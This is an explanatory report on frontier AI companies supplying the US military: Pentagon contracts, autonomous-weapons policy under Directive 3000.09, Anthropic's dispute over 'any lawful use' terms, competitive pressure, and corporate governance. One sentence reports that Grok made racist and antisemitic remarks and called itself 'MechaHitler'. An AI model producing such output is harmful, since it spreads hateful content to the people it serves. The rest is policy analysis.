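# Competition among AI developers and whether any of them can be trusted as a responsible military supplier

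## How AI companies became military suppliers, and what "responsible" could mean

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Their models are general-purpose, so the same system can draft a sales letter or summarise a stack of intelligence reports. Each developer publishes a usage policy that sets out what customers may do with its models. Since 2024 these companies have also been selling to armed forces, chiefly that of the United States. Observers disagree about whether competition weakens the companies' rules, and whether any one of them deserves more trust than the others as a military supplier.

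### From civilian product to Pentagon contract

Governments paid for much of the military technology of the last century. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) points out that businesses fund and advance most AI, and do so for civilian customers. The US Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War) therefore has to buy from firms whose main market lies elsewhere. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. However, in 2018 Google, facing staff protests, said it would not renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage.

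The newer developers entered the military market through established contractors. In November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's platform. According to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*, Meta opened its Llama models to defence work through many partners, including Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen.

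Direct contracts followed on 14 July 2025. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *CDAO Announces Partnerships with Frontier AI Companies* (2025) named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as recipients, each with a $200 million ceiling. The ceiling is the most the department may spend on each award, so it is little guide to what any company has earned. Bowden (2025), in *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts*, described the awards as two-year contracts for prototypes. Their stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had studied generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, for almost 18 months before choosing it as an area for investment.

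Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, noted that the department specified no missions for the agents, though it had earlier mentioned intelligence analysis, logistics and data collection. Albon also noted that Grok had recently made racist and antisemitic comments after an update and had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI, Grok's developer, got the same award ceiling as the other companies. In its notice, the office credits frontier companies in general with work on the risks of AI, but it names no standard of conduct that a supplier had to meet, and the awards should not be read as a judgement on which companies behave well.

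Adoption since then has been fast. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its staff access to commercial models. Gemini came first, and *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) reported the later arrival of ChatGPT and Grok. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, counted about 80,000 AI users that December. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that by September 2026 a senior official was claiming that many users in a single week. Michael has put the total workforce at three and a half million.

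### How a model reaches the military user

The simplest way for a developer to supply the military is to offer its own product on government-approved servers. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes a custom ChatGPT for unclassified work that runs in authorised government cloud infrastructure and has built-in safety controls. The Pentagon grades these cloud environments by "impact level". The version of Gemini on GenAI.mil is cleared for level 5, which covers unclassified information that still needs protection.

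An AI model can also reach the military through a contractor. In the 2024 arrangement, Palantir hosted Claude in its own accredited environment on Amazon's cloud, and the government customer worked in Palantir's software. Some contractors also alter the model. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, retrained Meta's Llama 3 for national security work and named the result Defense Llama. Meta lets others download Llama's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so a contractor can run and change it without using Meta's servers.

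AI companies also deploy models on classified government networks. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS* explains that Palantir's environment was at impact level 6, which holds information up to "secret", one step below top secret. In May 2026 the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced that SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle would deploy their technology at levels 6 and 7. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was missing from the list because of a dispute over safety restrictions. As of September, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

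Michael, quoted in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), said that secret and top secret work needs an "air-gapped" cloud, one that has no connection to outside systems and that only the department can use. A developer can monitor its public service for misuse by reading traffic on its own servers, but it cannot do this across an air gap unless the customer gives it access.

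The public knows least about the last route, which is running a model on or near a device in the field. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lists "Edge Data Mesh nodes" among the places where it embeds AI models. "Edge" is the industry's word for computing close to where data is produced, which for a military could mean in a forward unit with a poor connection. The office's notice does not identify the models that run on these nodes.

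### From office work to weapons

Most of the 2 million users are doing paperwork. Michael gives the example of the annual report to Congress. He says staff load the source papers into the system and get a draft in five hours instead of 200. This is his own estimate, and he is promoting the programme, but it is plausible that staff use the system for this kind of task.

The selling point of the Palantir partnership was intelligence analysis, with Claude finding patterns in large amounts of data and speeding up document review. Defense Llama goes slightly further, since it can help plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities.

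Decision support software gathers, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. In June 2026, Michael described a case in which people draw up the target list "independent of AI" and the model then works out when to strike a target they have selected, given the weather, the position of friendly forces and the likely consequences. This is an official's account of a programme that outsiders cannot inspect. Even on his account, the model's advice bears directly on the use of force.

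Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, are at the far end of the range. In July 2026 the defence news site C4ISRNET reported that the Marine Corps had chosen Bullfrog, which its maker, Allen Control Systems, calls an autonomous weapon system, to defend against drones. This example does not show a frontier developer working on such weapons. In April the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) found that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Demand for autonomy is still growing, and in September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new four-star command for autonomous warfare (Oliverio, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026).

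### What Directive 3000.09 requires, and what it leaves open

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive distinguishes the two by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent to find and destroy any tank of that model would be autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon can still point out potential targets to the operator, rank them and time its own fire, provided the operator chooses the target.

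Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over any use of force. Lawyers must review them, and they must go through realistic testing against an enemy who adapts. If they can't finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must break off or ask for further instructions.

Most autonomous weapons also need two rounds of senior approval. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the weapon enters service, a second approval is required, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Some defensive systems are exempt, mainly operator-supervised weapons that shoot down incoming objects, such as missiles, to protect a base or a crewed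 ship.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though press reports have often said it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that US policy "does not prohibit the development or employment" of lethal autonomous weapons. The directive permits a weapon that picks out and kills people by itself if the weapon gets both approvals. A commander who studies the situation and decides to launch a weapon that then chooses its own targets may have exercised "human judgment". The US government has described "appropriate" as a deliberately flexible term, and CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, noted that the 2023 revision left the directive's wording on "appropriate" human judgment unchanged.

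The directive has other gaps. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need, although a recent statute requires the department to tell Congress about any waiver. The directive excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and any system that is not a weapon system. That last exclusion matters most for frontier developers, because a language model that ranks targets on a planner's screen may well fall outside the directive. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive binds only the Department of Defense and so leaves out the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Human Rights Watch (2023) went further and argued that the directive makes it easier for the United States to keep developing and acquiring autonomous weapons.

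It is also only a policy, which the department can rewrite, though it must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on the department's use of AI models or on how reliable they must be.

"Any lawful use" is a contract term that lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, with no further limits set by the supplier. The Pentagon has also worded it as "all lawful purposes", and used the phrase "lawful operational use" in its May 2026 announcement. Such a term permits the model's use in an autonomous weapon that clears the department's own review, even if the developer's public usage policy prohibits it. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the permitted uses also expand whenever the law allows more. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to accept the term for mass domestic surveillance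 and fully autonomous weapons. Contract documents released that year give some evidence of what other suppliers agreed to.

### Three tests of a responsible supplier

Asking whether a company is responsible runs together several questions that can have different answers.

One possible test of a "responsible" supplier is whether it limits what it sells. The limit may be a contract clause, a red line (a use the company says it will not permit for any customer or price), or part of the safety stack (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer places around a model). A company that permits any lawful use and removes the refusals has set no limit of its own, even if its public statements are thoughtful.

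The next question is whether anyone can check that the limits are kept. The developer, an independent auditor or a committee of Congress could do this, but on classified networks it may be that nobody outside the department can. *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), sent by Senator Warren's office in July, complained that Congress and the public were not hearing how the military uses these tools "at all". Warren is a critic of the programme, but the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service also observed that the department had not publicly set out the full range of uses. A limit may be sincere even if nobody can check it, but outsiders then have no grounds for relying on it.

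The hardest criterion for a responsible supplier to meet is keeping its limits when doing so could lose it a contract or the government's goodwill. A company gives up nothing by forbidding a use that no customer has asked for, so the informative cases are those in which it had something to lose, and there have been few of them. A company that has never faced that choice is untested and should get neither credit nor blame.

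This does not require a view of anyone's motives, but it does assume that a supplier's own limits are worth having. Some people reject that assumption. A pacifist would say that no sale to a military is responsible, and a defence official might say that a vendor should not restrict an elected government.

A company can be more responsible than its rivals and still not be responsible enough to supply the military. A procurement officer who must buy from someone needs only a ranking, but a citizen who wonders whether these companies belong in military systems at all needs a minimum standard. Suppose one company sets two red lines that no outsider can verify and its competitor sets none. The first company ranks higher, but neither meets a standard that requires verifiable limits.

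People take three positions on whether any AI developer can be trusted as a responsible military supplier. Some argue that competition for money and government favour pushes every developer towards the same conduct, so none can be trusted, whatever it says about itself. Others reply that developers differ in ways that matter, and that customers, employees and governments should reward the more careful ones so that rivals have a reason to follow. A third group thinks both views are wrong to focus on the developers, because in a democracy the elected government, not the supplier, should decide how the military uses a tool.

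## The view that competition leaves no developer trustworthy

People who hold this view claim that markets and governments reward whichever supplier sets the fewest limits. They conclude that a company's stated values, even if its executives sincerely hold them, are a poor guide to what it will do when its customer is an armed force.

Critics arrive at this view for different reasons. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She objected in 2026 that attention to any company's red lines drew scrutiny away from the unreliability of the models. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, calls for new international law on autonomous weapons, and its case does not depend on any supplier's restraint. The journalist Robert Wright grouped three rivals together in Nonzero's *Iran and the immorality of OpenAI,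 Anthropic, and Google*.

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In the July 2025 agreements, all four suppliers agreed to build tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Commenting on the contracts, Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military technology at Cambridge, told Biddle that company engineers were "working in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Her remark supports the view that companies with very different reputations took on much the same work, though she did not say that the four are equally untrustworthy.

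### The steps of the argument

Safeguards cost a developer money, speed or contracts. Testing delays a release, monitoring needs staff, and a clause that forbids some use can lose the sale. The developer bears these costs itself, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that a company may have some profit motive to be careful, but argues that fierce competition can distort the balance of costs and benefits. The result may be a race to the bottom, in which each company drops costly safeguards because its rivals do. Felstead is writing about AI safety in general, and holders of this view extend the reasoning to military sales. (Formal models of such races exist too, and their results depend on the assumptions.)

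People who hold this view also argue that investors, staff and governments reward the company that drops the safeguard, so a company that holds out either gives way or loses the work to a competitor. According to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), the Pentagon's technology chief said in September that 90% of the classified AI workload had already left Anthropic. People who hold this view conclude that a company's stated values predict little about its conduct.

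That conclusion is stronger than the premises allow. If a company gives way, its values did fail to predict its conduct. But if it refuses and the military buys from another company, its values predicted its own conduct quite well, though not how the military would use AI.

### Where the pressure comes from

The largest commercial pressure is the cost of computing. Anthropic's figures are the easiest to examine because in October 2026 it published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before first selling shares to the public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the company's computing commitments at $750 billion. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand, while customers can cut their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain obligations could also trigger defaults on others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its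 S-1*, put the commitments nearer $800 billion and third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, even the lower figure equals about eleven years of revenue, although revenue had grown 45% in three months.

A company with such obligations needs to keep growing, but it isn't necessarily desperate. Anthropic could afford to lose a customer, since Mowshowitz also found that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year.

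The stock market adds a different kind of pressure. On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), after first offering 825 million at $70 to $78, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The sale raised more than $81.3 billion, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) ranked as the biggest ever by initial proceeds, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. In *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing, Parekh (2026) expected OpenAI to follow in 2027. Google's parent company has been listed for two decades, so all four developers that won Pentagon awards in 2025 may soon answer to public shareholders.

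According to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*, if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot, analysts may judge Anthropic slow and "too safe", even if the company thinks it made the right decision, and investors will complain when it reports its quarterly results. Anthropic told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company would slow development only alongside the rest of the industry.

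But outside shareholders cannot simply replace the management. Mowshowitz notes that a special class of shares lets Anthropic's founders keep most of the control over the company indefinitely. A falling share price would still make it harder to raise money and to pay staff in stock, but the founders could choose to accept those difficulties.

The Google protests over Project Maven showed that employees can check military sales, but holders of this view expect that check to weaken as pay rises. Felstead cites a package of more than $200 million that Meta gave to one engineer it hired from Apple. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, relayed a report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worried that new hires had not come for the company's mission. The headline is far harsher than the reported concern, and a second-hand account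 of one executive's worry is weak evidence about thousands of employees.

Military contracts bring in little money by comparison. The $200 million ceiling on each 2025 award is just over 1% of what Anthropic took in during a single quarter, though later classified agreements may be worth more. Developers need government goodwill more for other parts of their business. Data centres require permits and grid connections, and Washington decides which countries may buy the most advanced chips. Rivalry with China gives officials another reason to favour suppliers that cooperate. In *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Anthropic had warned investors its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list many possible risks in a prospectus, so the warning shows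 that Anthropic saw the danger but is not evidence that any official had refused it a permit.

The threat of punishment is better documented, and every other supplier could see what happened to Anthropic when it refused the Pentagon's terms. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for all lawful purposes, the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, according to the campaign group PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole*. That law gives the government emergency powers over private companies. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which can bar it from defence systems and contracts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include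 human extinction*, reported the company's warning that the fight could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Techdirt's *Anthropic's Statement To The 'Department Of War' Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) interpreted the company's conciliatory tone that March as a sign of duress.

### What 272 experts said about competition

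The broadest survey evidence comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The 272 participants assessed 24 risks over the five years to 2030, completing three rounds in late 2025. One risk was "competitive dynamics", which the researchers defined as AI developers or states racing for advantage and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems.

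Experts scored severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), and only for risks within their expertise. Competitive dynamics averaged 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from competition at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, a financial threshold low enough that one week of stock market losses could meet it.

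When the researchers asked about a world in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, the estimate for competition fell to about 7%, one of the largest drops in the study. Participants said that governments and the developers of general-purpose models had the most responsibility for dealing with AI risks. Saeri and colleagues concluded that, without outside constraints, the developers have "structural reasons not to act on that responsibility".

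This evidence supports the premise that competition is dangerous, but it doesn't show much about whether any one company can resist. The figures are averages of personal judgements, not measured frequencies. The panel wasn't asked about military suppliers or whether developers differ from one another, and the remark about structural reasons is the researchers' interpretation, not something the experts rated. The fall from 16.6% to 7% also suggests that the panel thought ordinary measures could do a lot about competition. Most people who think competition leaves no developer trustworthy would agree, since they want governments to impose such measures.

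### The charge that ethics is a product

Some critics go further and say that an ethical reputation is itself something a company sells. The investor publication ImpactAlpha's *In a dangerous world, impact investors look for the alpha* describes Anthropic, without criticizing it, as having "staked out a market position" as the safety-first supplier for businesses. After Anthropic loosened its main safety policy in February 2026, Khlaaf said in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that its earlier stance was a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing and now dropped to show it was "open for business". In SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, instead read the change as a sign of confidence in the product, not of military pressure.

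The charge matters because a good reputation may make military work easier to accept. An engineer who would not work for an arms maker may join a company with published red lines, and a customer who dislikes one chatbot's military ties can switch to another and feel the matter is settled. A speaker in *Why Iran is Attacking Data Centers w/ Sam Biddle* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, argued that switching from ChatGPT to Claude "accomplished nothing" beyond giving people something like a political act.

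Critics note that Anthropic's red lines still allow many military uses. The Nation (2026) wrote that the company had "actively sought its Pentagon contract". Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that Anthropic had agreed to missile and cyber defence uses in December 2025 and that the military used its models in the campaign against Iran. It called the company's position risk management rather than a coherent ethical framework. Amodei also does not reject fully autonomous weapons in principle. Wright, in Nonzero's *Dario Amodei isn't the hero we need*, quotes him as writing that they have "legitimate uses in defending democracy".

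Khlaaf argues on technical grounds that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is thin in practice. Often only one person separates the two, and people tend to accept a machine's recommendations, a habit known as automation bias. She argues that if Anthropic says its models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, they are also too unreliable to advise on targets. This does not strictly follow, because a reviewer with time and independent information will catch some errors, but the argument is much stronger when the reviewer has only seconds. She also claims, without naming a task or model, that generative models are often about 50% accurate, which is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

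The 2025 contracts called for the companies to give the Pentagon "risk forecasting", which includes predicting dangers from their own future products. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, called such self-reporting a conflict of interest.

A company can profit from an ethical reputation and still mean what it says. *The Cost of Conscience*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed to the written principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude as evidence of something beyond "media soundbites". Profiting from a reputation also gives a company a reason to protect it, at least where customers would notice a breach of its principles, though they probably would not notice one on a classified network.

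### If pressure decides, why do the companies differ?

Anthropic's refusal counts against this view. The company declared that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position on the two uses it had refused, and it gave up the classified work. If pressure always determined what developers do, Anthropic would have signed. Refusing did not ruin the company either. Less than nine months later, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion.

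People who hold this view reply that the refusal covered only two of many uses, and that the Pentagon replaced the supplier without changing its demands. PauseAI adds that in the same week Anthropic held to its refusal, it scrapped a pledge not to train a model unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures in advance. Several critics conclude that the public should not have to depend on any company's resolve. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, praised both Anthropic and OpenAI for their stance. But he insisted in the institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) that basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy". In *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Human Rights Watch likewise called on governments to act.

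This reply shows that one supplier's refusal doesn't protect anyone if another will take the contract, but not that the supplier who refused is as unreliable as the rest.

### Evidence that would count against the view

Some versions of the view risk being impossible to disprove. If an abandoned commitment proves that competition wins, and a kept one is "safety theater" (Khlaaf's phrase), then nothing a company does could count against the view. To be testable, it has to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

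If this view is right, Anthropic will eventually accept any lawful use, or something close to it, now that it has public shareholders and a damaged relationship with its government. It would be substantial evidence against the view if the company still held both red lines after several years and a few poor quarters, if a rival adopted similar limits without a law requiring them, or if the Pentagon returned to Anthropic on the company's terms. Researchers could also compare the usage policies that developers published before 2026 with the contracts they later signed. If the companies with stricter policies also obtained stricter terms, then stated values do predict conduct, at least in the contracts companies sign.

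The successful share sale shows that a company can defy the Pentagon and still raise money. But investors may have bought shares for Anthropic's growth and in spite of its red lines, so the sale is weaker evidence than it seems.

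## The view that developers differ and the difference is worth rewarding

Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 is also the best evidence for a more hopeful view. People who hold this view accept that competition is strong, but they think some companies give up more than others to keep their limits, and that rewarding those companies will lead rivals to copy them. Someone could agree that Anthropic behaved better than its rivals and still doubt that rewarding it will change what they do.

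### How a race to the top would work

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that it has to work with models near the frontier to make them safe, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. Such models are expensive, so the company needs customers. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post about its governance, Anthropic added that it must be technically and commercially viable to foster a "race to the top", a competition in which one company's higher standard pushes rivals to match it.

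Next, the company sets a standard that others can see and copy. Anthropic's was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Under that policy, the company would have to add stricter safeguards if, for example, a model became capable enough to help someone make a biological weapon.

Rivals then need a reason to follow. Business customers may ask why a competitor has no such policy, and researchers may prefer to work where one exists. Legislators may also require every company to meet a standard that one has shown to be affordable, and after that, ignoring it to save money would be illegal.

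Some of this has happened. When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February, it reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original, and that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic was grading its own work here, and the other companies may have been responding to governments as much as to a competitor. A more recent case is easier to trace. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to the same step, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

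But a company can afford all of these measures. Anthropic found that its safeguards against biological weapons had a reasonable cost, but that those it had sketched for stronger models might be impossible without collective action. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) therefore separates what it will do regardless of rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Some of its promises now depend on competitors. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. This comes close to making a race to the top company policy, but the promise does not cover safeguards that would be expensive to match.

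Companies can also follow a competitor that weakens its policies. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow, but worried that rivals would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

The theory fits military sales less well than office software. A business buying a chatbot usually wants one that is hard to misuse, so it may pay extra for safeguards. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits and punished the company that insisted on keeping them. In this market, the reward for restraint has to come from someone other than the military, such as civilian customers, staff or a legislature.

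### Why a promise kept at a loss tells more

Economists call an action a costly signal when its cost would have deterred an insincere person, which makes it evidence of sincerity. Suppose a company that refuses a contract loses *c* through forgone sales and official hostility, and gains *b* through new customers, easier hiring and good publicity. A company that cares only about money refuses when *b* is greater than *c*. A company that also places a value *v* on keeping its word refuses when *b* + *v* is greater than *c*. An observer can tell them apart only when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *v*, because then only the sincere company refuses. When *c* is smaller than *b*, both refuse, so an observer can't learn from a refusal whether a company is sincere.

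Anthropic's refusal seems informative, since the company lost its classified work and was designated a supply chain risk as a result. Anthropic may also have given up a great deal earlier by holding back the first version of Claude, although outsiders can't tell how ready the model was. The company reported in 2023 that it had trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and took the lead in consumer chatbots.

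The refusal would be a misleading signal if Anthropic expected to gain from it. Some people did switch from ChatGPT to Claude over military work, and the Pentagon contract was small beside the company's revenue. If managers expected the goodwill to be worth more than the contract, a purely commercial company would also have refused. The designation makes it less likely that they expected to gain, since few companies would invite one for the publicity. But when they refused, managers may have thought the Pentagon was bluffing, and the signal depends on what they expected to lose. Internal forecasts from that February would be much better evidence of this than later sales figures.

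The signal also concerns only two uses, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would handle a request to help choose targets. It is even weaker evidence about the promises that Anthropic has made conditional on its rivals' behaviour, since the company wrote those so that keeping them would not put it far behind.

OpenAI can also claim to have made a costly choice. It said that it had held off from classified work because its safeguards were not ready, which would have meant giving up sales, but nobody outside the company can confirm what it turned down. Signing in February does not prove that OpenAI was insincere, because a company that believes it can protect its limits by another method has no reason to refuse.

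### The case for staying in the room

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI argued that a written ban does little if the supplier can't enforce it, so a responsible company should take the contract and keep technical control. It published the piece the day after it reached a deal for classified networks. OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. To protect them, it would run its models only in the cloud, operate and update its own safety stack, and have security-cleared staff involved in the work. It also said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and had told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk.

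This argument is serious because it concerns whether anyone can check that limits are kept. When a developer can't see the network, its usage policy can't block a request, but a filter running on the server can. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's.

The agreement's weak point is its heavy reliance on technical measures. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", and it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 permits such weapons after senior review. OpenAI replied that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device, which a cloud-only agreement rules out. That is true of a weapon that must work without a connection. However, a drone with a reliable data link could take instructions from a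 distant server, and software that recommends targets can run entirely on a server.

Technical control also works only if the company is willing to use it. If the Pentagon asked OpenAI to remove a filter, the company would have to agree or risk the contract, which is much the same choice Anthropic faced. OpenAI said it could terminate the agreement if the government broke its terms, but didn't expect this to happen. It has not yet had to show whether it would keep a limit that could lose it a contract.

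Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika made a more general case for engagement in February 2025, when the company dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments. This is a reason to supply the military, but it doesn't help a customer distinguish a careful supplier from a careless one.

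### Boards, trusts and founders' votes

One refusal may reflect only who was in charge at the time. Some people who trust particular developers therefore point to legal structures that could hold a company to its purpose when its managers change.

In an ordinary corporation only the shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which pushes a board towards financial returns. Google and xAI are close to this model, although founders dominate both, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding a majority of the votes at Google's parent, Alphabet, and Musk controlling xAI's parent, SpaceX. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen traced xAI's original structure, like Anthropic's, to concerns about AI safety. Today neither Google nor xAI has a separate body that can put a public purpose ahead of shareholders' interests, so outsiders have to rely on the founders' judgement.

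Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them legal freedom to turn down a profitable sale but, as Anthropic pointed out, doesn't make them answerable to the public.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is Anthropic's attempt to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of stock. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors chosen by the Trust had become a majority. The Trust is also entitled to notice of certain major decisions, and since April it has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. None of these powers lets the trustees veto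 a contract, so if they objected to a military sale, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Anthropic has also said it doesn't expect the Trust to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) listed four trustees and an empty fifth seat. Richard Fontaine runs the defence think tank CNAS, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs belongs to a group that advises the government on national security. Their experience could help them judge military work, or make them more comfortable with it. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

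OpenAI's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has greater legal powers. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, explain that since the 2025 restructuring it appoints every director of the for-profit company, can veto major transactions, and can block company actions relating to safety and security. It has these powers despite holding a minority stake, which Gadinis (2026) put at about 26%, slightly below Microsoft's. But all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would mostly be using these powers against their own decisions.

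OpenAI is also the one prominent case in which such a body acted against management. In November 2023 the nonprofit's directors fired Altman, apparently in part over safety. About 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the board took Altman back, and the directors came under pressure to resign. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors may well have made OpenAI less safe. The episode also counts against the hope that staff will push a company towards caution, though some employees may simply have thought the board handled the matter badly.

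Fried acknowledged to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that Anthropic's Trust has never faced a comparable test. He and Reiter preferred its design because a large enough majority of shareholders could abolish the Trust, and that possibility would discourage trustees from going too far.

The stock market listing changed who holds that threat. The seven co-founders now control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and public shareholders divide the rest. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Outside investors therefore can't vote away Anthropic's red lines, but the Trust can't reliably defend them against the founders. For now, the red lines depend mainly on the founders' beliefs. The founders' share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the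 seven remain in the entity that holds it, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company from then on.

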